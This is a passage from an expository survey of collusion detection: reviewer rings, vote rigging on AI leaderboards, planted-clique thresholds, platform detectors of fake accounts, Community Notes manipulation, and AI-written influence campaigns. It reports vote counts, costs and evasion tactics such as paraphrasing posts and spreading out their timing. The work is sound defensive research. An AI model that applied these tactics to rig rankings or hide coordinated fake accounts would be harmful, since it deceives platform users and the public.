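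In another simulation, Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, made 5 per cent of reviewers colluders and tested four kinds of detector, each set to flag 5 per cent of honest reviewers. The best F1 score was 0.322, which corresponds to catching about 37 per cent of the colluders. F1 combines the share of colluders found with the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders. A perfect detector scores 1, but the highest possible score at these settings is 0.68, because a detector that caught every colluder would also flag almost as many honest reviewers.

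The most encouraging result comes from using review scores and reviewers' profiles instead of bids. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, 2026) planted rings of 2 to 150 colluders among 6,385 reviewers in data from the 2021 ICLR machine-learning conference. Ring members gave high scores to each other's papers and low scores to everyone else's. The software first grouped reviewers by research field and institution, then added and removed people to search for the version of each group whose scoring looked most suspicious.

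It produced a broad list and a narrow one. The broad list contained about 80 per cent of the ring, and Rabinovitz and colleagues report that about 55 per cent of the people on it were colluders. The 55 per cent figure can hold only for large rings, because the list had about 150 names even when the ring was small. With a ring of 30, at least 120 of them would be innocent. More than 90 per cent of the people on the narrow list were colluders when the ring was large, but the list contained only about a fifth of the ring.

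The broad list was statistically significant in all 20 runs once the planted ring had about 30 members, and the narrow list once it had about 120. With no ring planted, neither list was significant. The experiment favours the software because Rabinovitz and colleagues drew each ring from neighbouring research fields, where the software searches. They also had to match anonymous reviews to authors at random. With subtler collusion, the lists were significant less often.

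### Votes on leaderboards of AI models

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers from AI models and ranks the models by users' preferences. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks on a copy of its records containing about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker could usually recognise a chosen model's answers and always voted for that model.

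Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Moving one from second to first took 696. Near the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes raised a model from 129th to 125th. The attacker had to go through far more comparisons than these vote counts, about 206,000 for the move from fifth to first, because the chosen model rarely appeared.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient strategy that improved rankings with only hundreds of comparisons. In one demonstration it raised a model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised that model by one. In a smaller test reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), each of three models moved by more than four places when 10 per cent of the votes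 were adversarial.

Huang and colleagues tested a defence that compares each account's votes with those of typical users. It caught attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was not in the comparison, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly altered ranking allowed the defence to detect the second type too. With larger alterations, it caught more attackers, but the published ranking became less accurate for everyone else.

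Other defences make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 with no defences. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each action would cost about $2.20 more, or roughly $450,000 more for 206,000 comparisons. Min and colleagues evaluated several defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones.

Catching a single careful account is hard because it provides little evidence, not because the computation is slow. If all 129 models in the data were equally likely to appear, a given model would be in about 1.6 per cent of comparisons. Suppose ordinary users prefer that model half the time and the attacker always does. It would then take seven appearances, or about 450 comparisons, to reject chance as an explanation at the 1 per cent level.

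### Planted cliques in graphs of a few thousand vertices

Numerical tests on planted cliques use data that fit the theory exactly, so their results are easy to compare with √n. Angelini, Fachin and de Feo (2021) tested random searches, including Jerrum's, that add or remove one vertex at a time, in *Mismatching as a tool to enhance algorithmic performances of Monte Carlo methods*.

Jerrum's search failed on cliques far larger than √n. In graphs with 3,000 vertices, where √n is about 55, a few extremely slow runs began to dominate the average time once the clique had fewer than about 500 members. Angelini and colleagues used the faster half of the runs to estimate that the smallest clique the search can find grows as n^0.91. They warn that graphs of this size give only a rough exponent. The estimate is still useful because the setting Jerrum suggested falls in the one case that the proofs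 of Chen, Mossel and Zadik leave open.

A related search has a temperature, which controls how readily it gives up vertices it has collected. At the standard temperature, it couldn't find a clique of 50 among 2,000 vertices within 10 million rounds, even though the clique was larger than √n, which is about 45. At about three times that temperature, it found the clique. With the best temperature for each clique size, the search appeared to work down to about 0.61√n, or 27 members, the same limit as the message-passing algorithm.

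Angelini (2018), in *Parallel Tempering for the planted clique problem*, ran 19 copies of the search at different temperatures and let them swap states. At the sizes tested, this found cliques much smaller than 0.61√n, down to the statistical threshold. The running time grew roughly as n^5.78, so doubling the number of nodes multiplied it by about 55.

If that growth rate held for all n, the planted clique conjecture would be false. But tests on small graphs can't reliably distinguish it from quasi-polynomial growth. Suppose the true time grew as n^(c log n), and going from 1,000 to 2,000 vertices multiplied it by 55. Going from 500 to 1,000 would then multiply it by about 37, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 by about 81. Those factors are hard to tell from a constant 55 when each data point is an average over 20 graphs, but at a million vertices, doubling would multiply the time by about 2,500.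 Angelini therefore also tested a related problem on sparse graphs, where exhaustive search takes exponential time and the two kinds of growth are easier to separate. The time again looked polynomial, but nobody has proved that it remains polynomial on larger graphs.

### Where the planted groups lay relative to the thresholds

The conference data are not coin tosses, so √n is not the right yardstick for them. If chance links a fraction q of all pairs, the largest-eigenvalue test needs a ring larger than about

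$$\sqrt{\frac{nq}{1-q}}$$

which equals √n only when q is one half. Jecmen and colleagues do not report q, but their data put a rough ceiling on it. No group of eight or more honest authors in the AAMAS data had all bid for each other. A random graph with 398 vertices would probably contain such a group if q were above about 0.27, so the critical size is at most about 12. The same calculation for S2ORC gives about 21.

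| Planted group | Largest similar group without planting | Critical size for the eigenvalue test | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 398 AAMAS authors, full density | At most 7 | At most about 12 | Above the statistical threshold; the data don't settle the computational one |
| 10 of 984 S2ORC authors, full density | At most 9 | At most about 21 | The same |
| 12 of 984 S2ORC authors, 90% density | At least 12 | Not needed | Below the statistical threshold |
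| Rings of 2 or 3 among 92 simulated authors | Probably 3 or more | Not needed | Probably below the statistical threshold |
| Colluders in Xing and Brian's simulation | Unknown | Unknown | The data don't allow a placement |
| 30 of 6,385 ICLR reviewers | Unknown | Unknown | The data don't allow a placement |
| Leaderboard attackers | Not a graph problem | Not a graph problem | The thresholds don't apply |
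| Clique of 50 among 2,000 vertices | 17 | 45 | Above both |
| Smallest cliques found by parallel tempering | Almost as large | Well above the clique | Between the two |

The ceilings are only a guide, because real bids cluster by research topic, and these clusters also produce large eigenvalues. The placements are also based only on who bid for whom. Rabinovitz and colleagues could detect rings of 30, well below √6,385 (about 80), because scores and profiles carry information that a bidding graph lacks.

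For the S2ORC ring of 12 at 90 per cent density, the problem was a lack of information. Many honest groups were just as large and dense, so no detector that relied on size and density could have singled it out. The ring still got a member assigned to 21 per cent of its papers.

The rings of ten at full density are different because no honest group looked like them. Confirming this required an exhaustive search, which Jecmen and colleagues completed within their 24-hour limit. The same search on the altered data would have found the ring, so the detectors' failure on these rings is not evidence of computational hardness.

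Each detector searched for the group that scored highest on its own measure of density, but that group was often not the colluders. One detector did worse with more computation. When Jecmen and colleagues gave it ten extra starting points, it often found groups that scored higher on its measure but overlapped less with the colluders.

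## What working platforms show about detecting coordinated accounts

Large platforms regularly catch groups of colluding accounts that would be far too small to find in the coin-toss model. In August 2013 Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, the square root of which is about 24,500. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported that one detector found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram that month, about 80 per cent of them with fewer than 1,000 accounts.

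This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern networks where half of all pairs agree by chance. Two random Facebook users almost never like the same obscure Page in the same hour, so a group that keeps doing so stands out.

### Shared Likes and shared timing

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used against paid Likes. People who sell Likes control a limited number of accounts, so they must reuse them for many customers. The system looks for a group of users who all liked the same set of Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short time window. Each Page has its own window, so waiting between customers doesn't help sellers avoid detection.

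Finding the largest group of this kind is NP-hard in general. CopyCatch instead starts from many randomly chosen Likes and improves a candidate group around each one. Beutel and colleagues ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes. In a test of 20 runs, only about 13 per cent of the users it caught after the eleventh run were new, so it had probably found most of the groups that fit its definition.

The researchers also checked 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and confirmed that all of them involved deceit. The Likes came from malicious browser extensions in 13 clusters and from fake accounts in only five, so proof of personhood would not have stopped most of these clusters.

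CopyCatch also limits the harm from rings it doesn't catch. Suppose it flags any 20 accounts that like the same five Pages, with their Likes for each Page falling within a week. To avoid being flagged, a ring of 1,000 accounts that had all liked the same four Pages could add only about three Likes a day to any other Page.

SynchroTrap, the detector behind the 2013 figures, extended this idea to logins, photo uploads, app installations and Instagram follows. It counts two actions as a match if they share an IP address or a target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then clusters accounts whose actions match often enough over a longer period, such as a week. It compares only accounts with an address or target in common, so it doesn't have to examine every pair.

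In one month SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and found that over 99 per cent of the flagged accounts were malicious. The error rates in those samples imply that about 9,000 of all the flagged accounts were innocent.

Cao and colleagues, who built the detection system SynchroTrap, proved a limit on how many accounts could share one IP address without being caught. With one-hour windows over a week, that limit is about 10^49 accounts, which is too high to restrict any attacker. SynchroTrap still works because attackers have few machines and must meet their customers' deadlines.

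### A ring of 50 among a million accounts

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, including a ring of 50 that are all linked to one another. A link might mean that two accounts follow each other. The table compares two networks, one where half of all random pairs are linked and one where only 1 in 10,000 are.

| | Half of pairs | 1 in 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Links per ordinary account (standard deviation) | 500,000 (500) | 100 (10) |
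| Extra links per ring member | 25 | 49 |
| Largest eigenvalue from noise alone | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ring's own signal | 25 | 49 |
| Contacts shared by two ordinary accounts (standard deviation) | 250,000 (430) | 0.01 (0.1) |
| Extra contacts shared by two ring members | 36 | 48 |
| Largest clique likely to arise by chance | 33 | 3 |

If chance links a fraction q of the pairs among n accounts, the eigenvalue noise is about

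$$2\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$$

The noise falls from 1,000 to 20 as the network becomes sparse, while the ring's signal roughly doubles. The spectral test therefore misses the ring in the dense network but finds it easily in the sparse one. Even counting each account's links almost works in the sparse network, where only about three ordinary accounts have as many links as a typical ring member.

Exhaustive search also becomes fast. Each account has about 100 contacts, so checking which of them are linked to each other takes about 5 billion simple steps for the whole network. Four accounts all linked to one another would arise by chance in only about one network in 24. For rings whose members are all linked to each other, the gap between the statistical and computational thresholds has practically disappeared.

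A looser ring can still escape these tests. If only 10 per cent of the pairs in the ring are linked, its signal falls to 5, below the minimum of 10 needed to affect the largest eigenvalue. The ring would contain about 20 triangles, but about 167,000 would arise by chance across the network. A search with unlimited computing time would still find the ring, because a group of 50 with this many links would almost never arise by chance.

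Timing can expose even this ring. If a link counts only when the two accounts acted in the same hour of the week, just 1 in 168 chance links remains, and the expected number of chance triangles in the whole network drops from 167,000 to about 0.04. A ring that works to a schedule keeps its 20 triangles. Requiring a shared device or IP address has a similar effect, since unrelated accounts seldom have one in common.

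In real networks, honest groups can also be dense, as in the conference bids, and their members react to the same events at the same time. A platform therefore has to set its thresholds above the densest honest groups.

### FRAUDAR's guarantee

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) uses only the record of who follows or reviews whom, without timing. Links to more popular targets get less weight. A group's score is the total weight of the links inside it divided by the number of accounts and targets it contains. The algorithm starts with all accounts and targets, repeatedly removes the one that contributes the least weight, and returns the highest-scoring group it encounters. Its running time is almost proportional to the number of links.

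The algorithm's result always has at least half the highest possible score. In the best group, every member contributes at least the group's score, because removing a member who contributed less would raise the score. When the algorithm first removes a member of that group, everything else still present contributes at least as much as that member. Adding up these contributions counts each link twice, so the score at that moment is at least half the highest possible.

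This guarantee doesn't solve the planted clique problem, because the algorithm can return a group of any size. If half of all pairs in the million-account network are linked, the whole network has about 250,000 links per account and the ring of 50 has only 24.5, so the algorithm can satisfy the guarantee by returning every account. The sparse network has 50 links per account, so even there the guarantee would cover only rings of about 200 or more accounts, while the spectral test finds much smaller ones.

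The guarantee is more useful when the data are sparser still. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews with barely one review per account or business, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 paid accounts reviewing 100 businesses could post fewer than 100 reviews in total without being detected, assuming that at least half of each of those businesses' reviews are fake. But the difficulty of detection depends largely on the densest honest groups, so their Amazon data gave a weaker bound than their Wikipedia voting data despite being sparser overall.

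Paid accounts can try to look normal by also reviewing honest businesses. This doesn't lower the ring's score, because the weights depend only on how popular the ring's own customers are.

On a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that, on average, followed 68 per cent of a group of 4,313 accounts. Across the whole graph, only about one in 1.2 million possible follows existed. Hooi and colleagues inspected a sample and classed 57 per cent of the followers and 40 per cent of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the accounts FRAUDAR found had openly advertised follower-selling services, and Twitter had left them in place for seven years.

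The spectral approach also works on real data of this kind. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks*, used it to find a block of 83,208 followers on the Chinese network Weibo that was 81 per cent dense.

### Detectors in 2026

Newer detectors combine the pattern of links with what accounts write. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) surveys several that use graph neural networks, which classify an account using information about both the account and its neighbours. One of them, FraudSquad, adds a language model's numerical summary of each text to a graph of reviews, so it can look for accounts that post at the same times and use similar AI-generated phrasing.

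Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes detection based on behavioural signals and technical indicators. Meta also uses AI models to enforce its rules automatically. The company acted against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Methods such as CopyCatch would have hardly any actions to compare in the dormant accounts.

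### Manipulating Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, lets volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm models each rating as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint f_u matches the note's viewpoint f_n. A note normally needs a helpfulness above 0.40. If a large group with one viewpoint praises a note, the last term explains most of that praise, so i_n stays low.

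Colluders can get around this by appearing to disagree with each other on other notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X's Community Notes team, tested the core algorithm in simulations using real rating data. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes that scored below the median could cross the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings each. Attacking one note would cost about $30, mostly for phone plans to verify the accounts.

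X also runs safeguards that this test left out. It looks for raters whose ratings are unusually correlated, including cliques who rate the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active raters. These checks are most useful against rings that attack many notes, because each time the same accounts act together, they add to the evidence. Ten accounts that rate only one note together leave little evidence, so a faster algorithm wouldn't help much in detecting them.

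Selvam and colleagues therefore changed which ratings the system relies on. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Choosing contributors at random protects the score without identifying any colluders. If X asked a random 1 per cent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000.

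Suppressing good notes takes a larger share of raters. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20 per cent of raters worked together against notes with one viewpoint, no helpful note with that viewpoint was published, and other notes were almost unaffected. When raters were polarised and preferred to rate particular kinds of notes, as few as 5 per cent of them could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes.

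The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its final decisions. This filter stopped working when the share of raters who consistently marked down any helpful note reached about 12 per cent, because those raters were then influencing the decisions used to judge them. X's data contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent of them would be about 58,000 accounts.

Both studies measured weaknesses in simulations. Neither measured how often anyone has manipulated Community Notes in practice.

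### AI-run accounts that vary their behaviour

Language models make it easy to remove some of the similarities that detectors rely on. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by planting AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

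| Signal | Easy campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vaguer post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

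Comparing the meanings of posts detected every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half of its channels wrote in Russian and the other half in English. For campaigns that posted less often, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, although the scores look good. In one of these campaigns, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of its channels also flagged 17 per cent of genuine channels. Among the genuine channels, it flagged 30 per cent of those devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the Israeli ones.

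These detectors used only public messages. A platform can also see IP addresses and devices, which stay the same when a message is rewritten. Rings that sell follows or Likes also have to deliver them, so their accounts remain linked to their customers even if an AI system varies the timing and adds harmless activity.

Investigators have also found real campaigns of this kind. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that used language models to reword the same political messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a Russia-linked group used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, and that accounts seemingly from different parts of the world then posted them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked campaign whose operators had uploaded a document about creating accounts designed to evade platform detection.

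Cyber Security News reports that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X now post more slowly than before, and that many of the pro-Russia ones stay inactive for long stretches each day, as if asleep. Many still vary their content little. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found original content in only 10 per cent of posts from the inauthentic accounts it studied in 2026.

So far, there is evidence that AI weakens signals based on wording and close timing, but not that it similarly weakens signals based on devices or targets. Meta considers its behavioural and technical signals still effective against AI-generated content, though it bases this judgement on the operations it knows about. It had not yet seen attackers use autonomous AI agents at scale.

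*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) predicts that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that adapt to their communities and evade detectors that look for similar behaviour.

Honest users' use of AI could make detection harder too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram whose ordinary channels were all AI agents. Every detector failed, because the ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. This greater similarity is the text equivalent of a denser network. Real users who write with AI may be much more varied than these agents, which all used the same model and reacted to the same news.

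### The groups that platforms miss

Platforms can count only the coordinated groups they detect. SynchroTrap was right about 99 per cent of the accounts it flagged as malicious, but that figure does not measure what share of all malicious accounts it flagged. It also discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, so its results provide no evidence about smaller groups.

Facebook's other methods had found only 24 per cent of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for fake Page Likes, 11 per cent of those it flagged for Instagram follows, and 2 per cent of those it flagged for logins. The other methods were therefore missing most accounts of the kind SynchroTrap could find. Estimating how many accounts SynchroTrap missed would require the total number the other methods caught, which Facebook kept confidential. Even with that number, the estimate would be too low if both kinds of detector tended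 to miss the same careful rings.

Researchers can also buy fake activity, so they know exactly what a platform should find. In a 2025 experiment summarized in Small Wars Journal, researchers did this on seven large platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts produced over 100,000 interactions "with limited detection". This shows platforms miss a lot of commercial manipulation, but a test of services that anyone can buy can't measure how many private rings go unnoticed.
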